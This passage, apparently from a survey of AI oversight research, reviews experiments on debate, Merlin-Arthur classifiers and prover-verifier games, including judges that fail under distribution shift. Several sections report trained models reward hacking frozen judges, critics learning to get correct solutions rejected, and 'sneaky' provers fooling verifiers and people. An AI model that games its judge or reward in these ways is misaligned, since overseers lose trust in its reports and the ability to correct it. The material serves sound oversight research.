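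The clearest test used census records. The researchers trained Arthur to accept only men, let Merlin show one of 11 facts about each person, and penalised him for showing the person's sex. When Arthur had no soundness requirement, Merlin signalled sex indirectly by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to reach a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex despite the penalty. A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, which ended the discrimination.

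By comparison, it was easy to make six popular attribution methods produce misleading scores. For each method, the researchers trained an ordinary network that used sex to classify people with over 98% accuracy, yet the method's scores gave sex little importance.

Morgana cannot remove a correlation in the data. When the records included marital status and family relationships, which often reveal a person's sex, Merlin used those instead and Arthur was right 71% of the time. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees that a selection is informative but not that anyone should rely on it.

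These are small problems, and Turan and colleagues report that the method is hard to scale to larger images when the selectors choose individual pixels. In their version, a separate model first turns each image into a list of recognisable concepts, and Merlin and Morgana choose from that list. This worked better than choosing pixels on large and logically complicated images.

### Exhibits judged alone or together

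Arthur judges each selection by itself, whereas a debate judge sees both sides' evidence together, which can let a code keep working in a debate. Wäldchen and colleagues prove this with an example that can be reproduced with just two cells, each black or white. An image belongs to class A if its cells have the same colour and to class B if they differ, so one cell alone gives no information about the class.

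Suppose the honest debater shows the left cell for A and the right cell for B, and the judge knows this code. If the opponent reveals the other cell, the judge sees the whole image and answers correctly. Otherwise, the judge infers the correct answer from which cell was shown. The code is safe in debate because the opponent can only add evidence. But if Morgana showed only the right cell of an A image, the judge would answer B.

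Wäldchen and colleagues see this as a reason why debate can't offer the same guarantee. For oversight, it is arguably a point in favour of debate, since the judge is right every time, which no Arthur limited to one cell could be. Hammond and Adam-Day compare what the two methods can solve in theory. Merlin-Arthur classifiers, in which Arthur judges each exhibit without hearing a rebuttal, can solve problems in MA (roughly NP with a verifier that may toss coins), while debate with many turns reaches PSPACE.

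It also prevents Arthur from becoming more sceptical of a side that shows weak evidence, because he doesn't know who chose what he sees.

### Retrieved documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question from documents found by a search system. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana each hide 60% of a retrieved passage, usually in whole sentences, by blocking Arthur's attention to that text.

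To decide what to hide, a program hides one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin hides the sentences whose absence leaves the right answer most likely. Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely, where abstaining doesn't count as wrong. Arthur then trains on three versions of the passage with the loss

$$\tfrac14 L_{\text{original}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{Merlin}} + \tfrac14 L_{\text{Morgana}}.$$

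On the first two versions, Arthur's target is the right answer. On Morgana's version, the loss is the average of his losses for the right answer and for "Reject". Deiseroth and colleagues kept the right answer as a target because Morgana sometimes fails to remove the evidence, and an Arthur trained only to reject might learn to reject any passage with gaps. This differs slightly from the image version, where any mixture of the two responses was equally good. An average of two log losses is smallest when each response has probability one half, so it also discourages Arthur from becoming certain of either.

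The table gives percentages for Qwen3-4B, the largest of their three models. Completeness and soundness cover only the questions that a model answers correctly from the full passage.

| Questions | Training | Accuracy, full passage | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | None | 46 | 97 | 92 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 81 | 99 | 84 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 80 | 95 | 98 |
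| HotpotQA | None | 44 | 94 | 39 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 84 | 99 | 24 |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 86 | 93 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | None | 37 | 98 | 91 |
| TriviaQA | Ordinary fine-tuning | 62 | 98 | 92 |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 62 | 100 | 85 |

HotpotQA has no unanswerable questions, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to always answer, and its soundness fell to 24%. Training on Morgana's passages supplied the missing examples and raised soundness to 92%, without anyone having to write or label unanswerable questions. Every model's prompt included an instruction to reject questions that the passage didn't answer, so the instruction alone was not enough. On TriviaQA, however, the method made this model less sound.

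Deiseroth and colleagues also calculated how much information provably passed from the passage to the answer. On HotpotQA, it rose from zero to between 0.31 and 0.37 bits, depending on the model. These figures assume that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are about 1, which the researchers argue for but do not measure. The TriviaQA figures are harder to interpret because, for the smallest model, both kinds of training gave 99% completeness and 91% soundness, yet the reported information was 0.03 bits for one and 0.29 for the other.

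*Bounding Hallucinations*, a later article by Parcalabescu about the same project, uses a stricter definition of soundness. Arthur must abstain on Morgana's passages, because if a passage no longer settles the question, a right answer must have come from memory or luck. The article covers five sets of questions. The rate of wrong answers on passages without enough evidence was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

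Parcalabescu also reports a test on 100 legal questions about the case file for a hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which the file didn't settle. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Merlin and Morgana on quite different material recognised 20 of the 22 as unsettled. The same model trained without them recognised 11, and the best of four leading commercial models recognised 16. The result is promising but preliminary, because each model answered each question once and all the questions came from one case.

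All these adversaries can only hide evidence. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a retrieval system trained against an adversary that fabricates whole documents, which suits a system that searches the open web. If a debate guarantees that evidence is authentic, the judge should be trained against debaters who hide evidence.

### What robustness costs

Hostile training had little effect on accuracy when the model saw full passages, but it reduced performance on partial views. On HotpotQA, completeness was 98 or 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and between 90 and 94% after Merlin-Arthur training. Deiseroth and colleagues attribute part of this difference to spurious clues that the ordinary model accepted, which would make the real loss smaller than the difference in completeness. With digits, the loss grew as fewer pixels were visible, and a debate that reveals 4 of 36 cells is close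 to the end of the range where the loss was largest.

In the legal test, the Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts on the 100 questions, against 15 for the commercial model with the highest overall accuracy. The Merlin-Arthur model's overall accuracy was still lower, so it must have abstained on at least ten questions that could be answered from the file. Developers can adjust the balance between wrong answers and abstentions by changing the weights in the loss. The right setting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

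Abstention creates a further difficulty in debate because it has to be scored. If it counts as a draw, a debater with a hopeless case can try to confuse the judge into abstaining. If it counts against whoever made the claim, an opponent can defeat true claims by confusing the judge. The choice of rule matters little when decisive evidence fits within the limit on exhibits, as it did in the majority example, but in many debates it won't fit.

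Training also takes longer. For the smallest language model, choosing what to hide added 3 seconds to a 6-second training step when the selectors hid sentences, and 22 seconds when they hid single tokens.

### When the training adversary is too weak

A high soundness score may mean that Arthur is hard to fool or that Morgana is bad at fooling him. The theorem accounts for this with $\alpha$, the relative success rate. Among inputs that contain a selection Merlin could use to convince Arthur of a certain class, $\alpha$ compares how often Morgana convinces Arthur of that class when it is wrong with how often Merlin does when it is right. If $\epsilon_c$ is 10% and $\epsilon_s$ is 1%, the guaranteed precision is 0.89 when $\alpha = 1$ but only 0.37 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

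Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case in which the difference is extreme. Images in one class have a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. Each of these images has a partner in the other class with the same pixels among many others. Merlin proves the first class by showing the pixels that give the right total, which is easy because they are the only non-zero ones. For the second class, he shows one more pixel. To fool Arthur, Morgana has to find pixels that add up to the total in an image from the second class, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur therefore appears perfectly sound, although the pixels Merlin shows for the first class appear just as often in the second. A debater with more computing power could find them and win with a false claim.

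The theorem implies that a weak Morgana lowers the measured $\epsilon_s$, so anyone who assumes that $\alpha = 1$ will calculate a guarantee that is too high. This contradicts Parcalabescu, who states that a weak Morgana makes the guarantee too pessimistic but never wrong. A weak Merlin does make the guarantee pessimistic, as happened with the digits when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana could run a new search on each test image.

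The Morgana used for documents ranks sentences by hiding them one at a time, which may weaken Arthur's training. If two sentences state the same decisive fact, hiding either one changes little, so both rank low and she may leave both in place. Arthur then gets less practice at noticing that such a fact is missing. The network version of Morgana for images had a different weakness. Her training tended to diverge once Arthur had become hard to fool, and she needed time to recover before she could exploit any new mistake. A search program that started afresh on each image could find such mistakes at once.

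When the small-image judges were retrained, the agents sampled masks at random. An adversary that does this would usually miss a single misleading mask that a debater with a full search would find. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors test Arthur with their own Morgana, and stress that it must have as much computational power as the Merlin that selects evidence in deployment. The equivalent for a debate judge is the test that Anil and colleagues ran on their frozen verifiers, with the adversary given at least as much search as the debaters will have.

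## Language-model judges facing trained debaters

A debater in the image experiments could influence the judge only by choosing cells. A language-model judge reads a transcript in which the debaters choose the quotations and also write the argument around them. As with a frozen pixel judge, one danger is that debaters trained against fixed scoring will find whatever the judge scores too highly.

The comparison is looser in other respects. Developers typically train text judges on ordinary text, perhaps also on people's verdicts on earlier debates, and seldom on random excerpts. Nobody can therefore say exactly what rule for selecting evidence the training data reflects. In many experiments the judge also sees the whole problem, and the debaters' only advantage is better reasoning.

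Written arguments call for a correction of their own, on top of the one for selection. If $w$ stands for the debaters' words, the judge must multiply its odds by one more ratio:

$$\frac{P(w \mid x_S, S, A)}{P(w \mid x_S, S, B)}.$$

This ratio compares how likely the debaters would be to write these words under each answer. It can be large for a calculation the judge can check, because a debater defending a false answer would struggle to produce one. It should be close to 1 for a confident tone, because a debater defending a false answer can easily sound confident too. A judge that learned from people who tended to sound sure when they were right will treat confidence as evidence, even after debaters have learned to sound sure about everything. The distribution shift therefore includes changes in style as well as in the choice of evidence.

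### Sentences chosen to convince a judge

The text experiment closest to the pixel debates comes from *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019). Each agent defended one answer to a multiple-choice question about a passage, and could do so only by choosing sentences from the passage to show the judge.

The questions came from English exams for Chinese students. The main judge was BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to answer questions from whole passages. Judging from a few chosen sentences therefore exposed it to both the masking shift and the selection shift. Some agents tried every sentence on the judge and kept the one that most raised the probability it assigned to their answer. Others were networks trained to predict the judge's output.

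Some of the sentences that swayed the judge did not support the answers they were chosen for. In a passage about a Chinese tower, the agents for two wrong answers each found such a sentence. The judge answered correctly when it read the sentences for all four answers together.

Perez and his co-authors also compared chosen sentences with random ones, which later text studies rarely do. They trained one judge only on short passages and tested it on long ones. They trained another on middle-school questions and tested it on high-school questions. Agents arguing for different answers competed in pairs, and each agent supplied half the sentences. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

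| What the judge read | Long passages | High-school questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Whole passage | 44.1 | 50.7 |
| Random sentences | 44.7 | 47.0 |
| Sentences chosen for similar wording to the answer | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Sentences chosen by searching the judge | 49.6 | 53.0 |

Sentences from competing agents helped more than random sentences, although the judge had trained on neither. Much of the benefit seems to come from relevance, since on long passages, agents that only matched words did as well as agents that used the judge to search for sentences. Better training data helped more, because a judge trained on passages of every length reached 60.0% on the long ones.

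People were easier to persuade of the truth, but selected evidence misled them too. With no passage to read, they picked the right answer 52.5% of the time and any particular wrong answer 15.8% of the time. After reading one genuine sentence chosen by the best agent, they picked that agent's answer 74.6% of the time when it was right and 31.1% of the time when it was wrong, nearly double the 15.8% baseline.

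Agents that searched the judge directly convinced people less often than agents that only predicted its reactions (38.4% against 42.0%, counting right and wrong answers together). Perez and colleagues suggest that the search sometimes found sentences that exploited a quirk of the judge, which would be another case of the winner's curse. The figures are weak evidence about current models because the judges are long out of date, and the best of them answered only 69.4% of the exam questions correctly from the full passage. The design is still useful because the agents could only select sentences from the passage.

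### Debaters that also write

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), a model with 8 billion parameters wrote the arguments for both sides of questions about short stories, which the judge could see only through quotations. The researchers had fine-tuned the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on people's verdicts in two earlier studies. It never trained on transcripts from the new debaters, yet its accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points as they learned to win. Accuracy showed no similar rise when a consultant trained against the same judge.

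The judge showed a sign of distribution shift before the consultant had been trained to win, accepting only 36% of its claims although half were true. Arnesen and his co-authors suspect that the judge, which had learned from human and GPT-4 consultants, was sceptical of a weaker or unfamiliar writer. Apparently, an unfamiliar style can make a judge less likely to support a debater, not only more likely.

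### A critic for competition mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can protect a frozen judge through a long training run. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward without doing the task better.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used competition mathematics problems. They knew the answers but used them only to measure the results. Each debate went like this:

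1. The first debater, the solver, reasons in private, then writes out a solution and a final answer.
2. The second debater, the critic, reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$.

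One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic and learned from both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver with no critic, which amounts to an open consultancy, and another rewarded by an answer checker instead of the judge.

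They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let $C_a$ and $C_r$ be the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and $W_a$ and $W_r$ the same numbers for wrong solutions. Then

$$\text{correlation} = \frac{C_a W_r - C_r W_a}{\sqrt{(C_a+C_r)(W_a+W_r)(C_a+W_a)(C_r+W_r)}}.$$

The correlation between a judge's verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When most solutions are correct, a judge can fail and still have high accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of them along with 10 wrong ones. Its correlation is 0.58. If it later accepts 74 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its correlation drops to 0.24.

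Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. By then the solver had learned ways of presenting its work that won votes for wrong answers. With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy with debate lasted as training continued. Developers who didn't know the answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop a run that had no critic.

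The evidence comes from few runs: three without a critic, four debates with different word limits or prompts, and one with true answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Debate training also used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that learns more slowly takes longer to find a judge's weaknesses, which may explain part of the delay, though it explains the higher peak less well.

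The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. This judge lasted longer with a critique than without a critic, and longest when the solver could also reply to the critique. With the reply, the solver came close to the accuracy it had reached under the stronger judge with a critique alone. The reply had not helped the stronger judge in preliminary runs.

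When the solver was rewarded for correct answers, it scored much better on its training problems than on new ones. The gap was small when it was rewarded for the judge's votes, and stayed fairly small when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A debater that writes can learn one persuasive habit and reuse it across questions, while the agents in the image debates had to search afresh for a misleading mask on each picture.

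### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a penalty that grew the further it went over. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques became much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team thinks that debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

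The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before attacking it and can tailor its critique, while the solver has to write something that will survive whatever critique follows. Moving second was also an advantage in the 2018 pixel debate.

Even with the limit, the critics quibbled about the wording of problems and relied on emphasis, though they also often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. With those instructions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it was rewarded only for the judge's votes against the solver. The reward also overrode the instructions of solvers that the researchers had told to give wrong answers, and these solvers learned to solve the problems.

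Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate a dishonest critic because they keep only the solver's first answer at deployment. They care about something close to selection accuracy in the image debates, where the opponent also kept the first agent honest by threatening to confuse the judge. They are less comfortable with the word limit. Some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that stops the critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from exposing a subtle mistake.

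Another experiment suggests that the judge limited how well the critic learned. Kenton and his co-authors trained the critic with a fixed solver, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict. They don't know whether the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or the judge was too unlikely to change its verdict.

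### Critics that get correct answers rejected

A similar experiment had a less reassuring result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to the harder problems in MATH, a standard maths benchmark. They used two frozen judges, the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B and a copy of the Qwen model.

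The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weaker judge, accuracy under debate fell between accuracy under consultancy and accuracy from training on the true answers, as the researchers had hoped. With the stronger judge, which classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, the methods performed similarly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, even correct ones. In four-turn debates with the weaker judge, agreement between the verdicts and the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge's agreement with the truth also fell, but more slowly.

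The training method may explain how the proposer could improve while the judge was rejecting its best work. It ran eight debates on each problem and rewarded the proposer according to how far each result was above or below the average of the eight. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are correct. The average acceptance rate is 12.5%, so a correct solution scores on average 7.5 percentage points above it and a wrong one 7.5 below. Harshness that affects all solutions equally cancels out. The proposer stops learning only if the critic becomes so effective that correct solutions do no better than wrong ones.

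Wells and colleagues blame the game's rules, under which the critic speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects a solution. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They also stress that the results come from a single random seed and that they had put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts.

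### When a critic is worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues did not train any of the models, and they let the critic agree with the proposed solution or reject it rather than always oppose it. They tested eight combinations of a stronger debater, a weaker judge and a subject. In five, a critic improved the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and on wrong ones) by 5.8 to 14.3 points over consultancy. The other three showed no clear change.

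Two conditions appeared to separate the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that one judge that gained nothing on coding problems had checked the work in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% once a critic joined. With so few combinations, the two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis.

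Even a judge that benefited did not check the critic's claims very well. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this difference arises because critics tend to be wrong about harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly approving whatever the critic said. That does little harm while the critic is accurate and has no reason to mislead, but a critic trained to get solutions rejected could easily exploit such a judge.

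Julian Michael, who worked on the short-story studies, said that a set-up in which the critic is free to agree is closer to an elaborate grading tool than to a debate. Elasky and his co-authors accept that their set-up is not adversarial. Their results show what a useful critic can add, but not whether it would remain useful if it were trained to win.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judge sees | Who trains | Opposition | What happened to the judge |
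|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Quotations and arguments | Both debaters | Assigned sides | Accuracy rose by about 4 points |
| Kenton and colleagues | The whole problem, the solution and a short critique | Solver and critic | Critic earns reward only for rejection | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic |
| Wells and colleagues | The whole problem and the debate | Proposer and critic | Critic earns reward only for rejection | Increasingly rejected correct solutions |
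| Elasky and colleagues | The whole problem and the debate | Nobody | Critic may agree | More accurate in five of eight combinations |

The two studies that trained critics for mathematics gave them nearly the same incentives. In the main Google DeepMind runs, the critic also spoke last and gained only from rejection. Those features alone can't be enough to ruin a judge.

Critique length is the most likely explanation for the different results, because the Google DeepMind judge also failed when the critic had no length limit. Wells and his co-authors allowed 768 tokens a turn, several times the length of the longest critique in the other study. The strength of the judge also matters, since weaker judges failed sooner in both studies. Kenton and colleagues add that the MATH problems were too easy for the Qwen model, which would leave an honest critic few real mistakes to find. Because the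 studies differ in all these ways, it is impossible to tell from them how much each difference contributed.

It is unclear whether the critic has to train at all. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, a fixed critic was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) suggests that an untrained critic can help. Instead of training the models, the researchers sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, had a judge score every pair, and studied what happened when each side submitted the best of several attempts. On coding problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic without this selection removed the effect, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain.

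This method selects separately within each problem, so it can't produce the general habits that training does. The main experiments also covered only 28 problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a trained critic might be useful against a solver under more pressure, and the Google DeepMind solver was under much more.

### Evidence and rhetoric

Judges in the mathematics studies saw the whole problem, so they did not fail for lack of source material. The debaters misled them by how they wrote and by which steps of their reasoning they showed. Elasky and colleagues measured the effect of advocacy by comparing the judge's scores with and without the proposer's defence of a solution. On mathematics, with the larger Qwen models, the judge scored 0.641 when it saw only the solution and 0.535 when it also read the defence, on a measure that weights correct and wrong solutions equally. The evidence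 was the same in both cases, but the extra argument made the judge agree too readily. Mathematics scores also fell with the other two pairs of models, but on logic and coding a defence usually did no harm and sometimes helped.

Presentation can sway a judge even without an argument. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to pairs of responses and then swapped the labels. Judges favoured whichever response carried the more recent date. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose a response 7 points more often when it was credited to a person and its rival to an unknown source than when the labels were swapped.

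The effect of selection is clearest in the 2019 experiment, where the agents wrote nothing and still nearly doubled the appeal of wrong answers. People judging written consultancies can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues, citing experiments by Michael and co-authors, note that many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate also seems to succeed partly because it supplies evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage on reading questions shrinks when the judge can read the passage.

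The short-story debates contained both quotations and arguments, and Arnesen and colleagues partly identified what helped the judge. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised accuracy to 72%, and showing it both consultants' speeches together raised it to 75%. Debate, in which the two sides could also reply to each other, gave 77%. Most of the gain came from seeing both cases. Debates with no chance to reply were just as accurate, so rebuttal, which the theory of debate relies on, contributed little.

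As the debaters trained, they quoted 96% more words from the stories, while the consultant appeared to quote less and repeated itself more. The debaters' new skills also worked on an untrained GPT-4o judge they had never trained against. Their win rates with it had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates before the original judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that debaters learned to offer better evidence, while consultants learned to please one particular judge. However, the increase in quoting does not itself show that debaters chose better quotations.

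Good evidence from both sides doesn't help a judge that fails to weigh it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), language-model judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, with no debater hiding evidence or arguing for either side. When the evidence really conflicted but a judge still chose one side, its list usually included evidence for the other. With two open-weight judges this happened less often, in 47% and 35% of such cases.

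An experiment could separate the two effects by showing the judge only the debaters' quotations at several points during training, with random excerpts of the same length as a baseline. If accuracy rose on the quotations alone, the debaters would be choosing better evidence, but if it rose only when the arguments were included, the improvement would have come from the writing. The same comparison in a consultancy would show whether a consultant misleads the judge mainly by what it leaves out or by what it writes.

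## Which training fixes carry over to oversight without known answers

Most of the training fixes require known answers, but debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the right answer. Retraining a judge on the evidence that debaters choose, or training it against a hostile selector such as Morgana, requires someone to know which verdict was right.

Irving and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, when they called joint training of the judge and agents "particularly bad as a test of debate". Their frozen judge had also learned from labelled digits, so they accepted some use of known answers. But a frozen judge uses the answers only before the debates, when it trains on random pixels, whereas a judge that keeps training receives the answer to every image the agents debate. Anyone who had those answers could leave out the debate and reward the agents directly for correct answers.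 The Google DeepMind researchers did this for comparison in their mathematics experiments and got better results than with debate.

### A laboratory test or a safeguard

The researchers behind the 2026 image study retrained their judges anyway, for a reason that partly answers the objection. Results from a frozen judge can't show whether an opponent helps in the way the complexity theory predicts or acts only as a regulariser. Retraining removes many of the errors that a regulariser would guard against, so any advantage that debate kept would be better evidence for the theory. (As it turned out, debate kept no clear advantage.)

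Retraining is therefore reasonable as a laboratory test. The experimenters need the answers anyway to mark the results, and the retrained judge stands in for one that has learned how debaters behave. As a safeguard in real use, the same retraining would require answers to questions that people can't answer. The researchers accept this, and add that even a model built to imitate human judgement could get only limited further training before that caused its own alignment problems.

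Developers could still train a judge on questions with known answers, freeze it, and then use it on questions without. Write $K$ for the questions with known answers and $\pi$ for the debaters in training. The judge learns to keep

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim K}\big[-\log J_y(\pi(x))\big]$$

small. In use, the questions come from another collection $U$, and the debaters have become $\pi'$ by training further against the frozen judge. The loss that matters is then

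$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim U}\big[-\log J_y(\pi'(x))\big].$$

Nobody can measure this loss, because nobody knows $y$. Good training results are evidence about it only if the judge's skill carries over both to new questions and to debaters that have adapted to the judge.

### A judge that learned alongside its debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) described an early attempt to retrain a language-model judge. The questions were about long stories that the judge could not read, and each had two possible answers. A single model, fine-tuned from Claude 2, argued for both answers. Each side wrote one argument without seeing the other's, and a program marked which quotations came from the story. A side's reward was the judge's score for its answer minus the score for the rival answer. The judge trained on the right answers to 1,586 questions.

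Before the team started training the judge, the debater had learned to begin its defense of a wrong answer by admitting that the right one might seem correct at first glance. This persuaded the judge, but it stopped being a problem once the judge was trained too.

On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. The team tested every version of the judge on the same range of debaters, so the improvement came from the judge. They also trained a "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers but no arguments. Its accuracy stayed at about 67%, which suggests the main judge had learned to read arguments better and not just picked up patterns in the answers.

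Arnesen and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as an attempt that did not significantly raise judge accuracy. The gain was small, equivalent to 23 questions out of 500, and accuracy did not clearly rise as the debaters got stronger. Accuracy fell substantially when the better debater argued for the wrong answer, although the trained judge handled this better than the untrained one.

These results show some transfer to new questions of the same kind. Radhakrishnan proposed a much harder test, which comes close to the situation that oversight is for:

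1. Train a judge and debaters together on several tasks with known answers.
2. Choose a new task whose answers the experimenters know but keep from the judge.
3. Freeze the judge and train debaters on the new task, preferably ones that don't share weights with the earlier debaters.
4. Check whether the judge's verdicts become reliable as the debaters improve.

The team had too few tasks to run it.

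### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI retrained a judge on solutions to school mathematics problems. The judge, which they call a verifier, was usually much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions. That model played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to get wrong ones accepted. Each round went like this:

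1. Train a new verifier on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it in both roles.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the training data for the next verifier.

The verifier learned from pairs of solutions to the same problem. If $V(z)$ is its score for solution $z$, training raised

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V(z_{\text{correct}})-V(z_{\text{wrong}}))}},$$

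which is close to 1 when the correct solution scores much higher. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so the verifier did not train on problems that the prover had practised.

In a test that the image study lacks, they then froze verifiers from different rounds and trained new sneaky provers against them, using three kinds of reward. Verifiers from later rounds generally took longer to break. When the verifier had used a hundredth of the prover's training computation, no attack on a verifier from after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had used a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack still worked until round 4.

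The results depended on the relative strength of the prover and verifier, and on how the prover was rewarded. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable. One as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. When the prover was rewarded only if its solution was right in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, the verifiers did not steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. That would be an example of the "tell" that Anil and colleagues warned about.

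The most encouraging result is that human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution and no retraining, judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. They also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, according to a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. Training against a small model therefore seems to carry over to human judges in both directions, and it also produces wrong solutions that fool people. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a prover trained only to be correct, but that prover's solutions eventually became unreadable.

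This method uses known answers both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. The researchers hope that a verifier trained on many subjects with known answers will also work on subjects without them, but they trained on only one collection of problems and did not test this.

### Retraining a reward model in rounds

The same paper includes an experiment closer to ordinary training from human feedback, where the judge is a reward model trained to predict people's scores. Kirchner and colleagues call it iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. The prover had no assigned role and was trained only to get a high score. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. The researchers then collected right and wrong solutions from every stage of the decline and trained the next verifier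 on them.

Later verifiers mostly took longer to break, although verifiers of one size became somewhat quicker to break partway through. Medium-sized verifiers improved the most. They sometimes also became more resistant to the other two kinds of attack. The researchers found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions (this too was a pilot study).

The method looks suitable for harder questions in that the prover's reward does not depend on known answers. But the researchers needed known answers to sort the prover's solutions into right and wrong, and to notice that it had begun to exploit the verifier, because otherwise they would have seen only its score rising.

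### Cross-fitted debates

The debates a judge learns from can also be unrepresentative if the debaters have already practised on the same questions. *Beyond Risk Cues* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in ScamCourt, a system that decides whether a YouTube video promotes a scam. A prosecution and a defence argue from the video's images and text, a program checks their quotations, and a judge gives a verdict.

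The debater learned by imitating arguments that GPT-5.5 had written about the training videos. If it then debated those same videos, it might partly repeat arguments it remembered. On a new video it has to find its own. A judge trained on the remembered arguments would be like a juror who had watched only mock trials that the lawyers had rehearsed with a coach. Wang and colleagues avoided this with cross-fitting:

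1. Split the 5,290 training videos into halves A and B, with a similar mix of videos in each.
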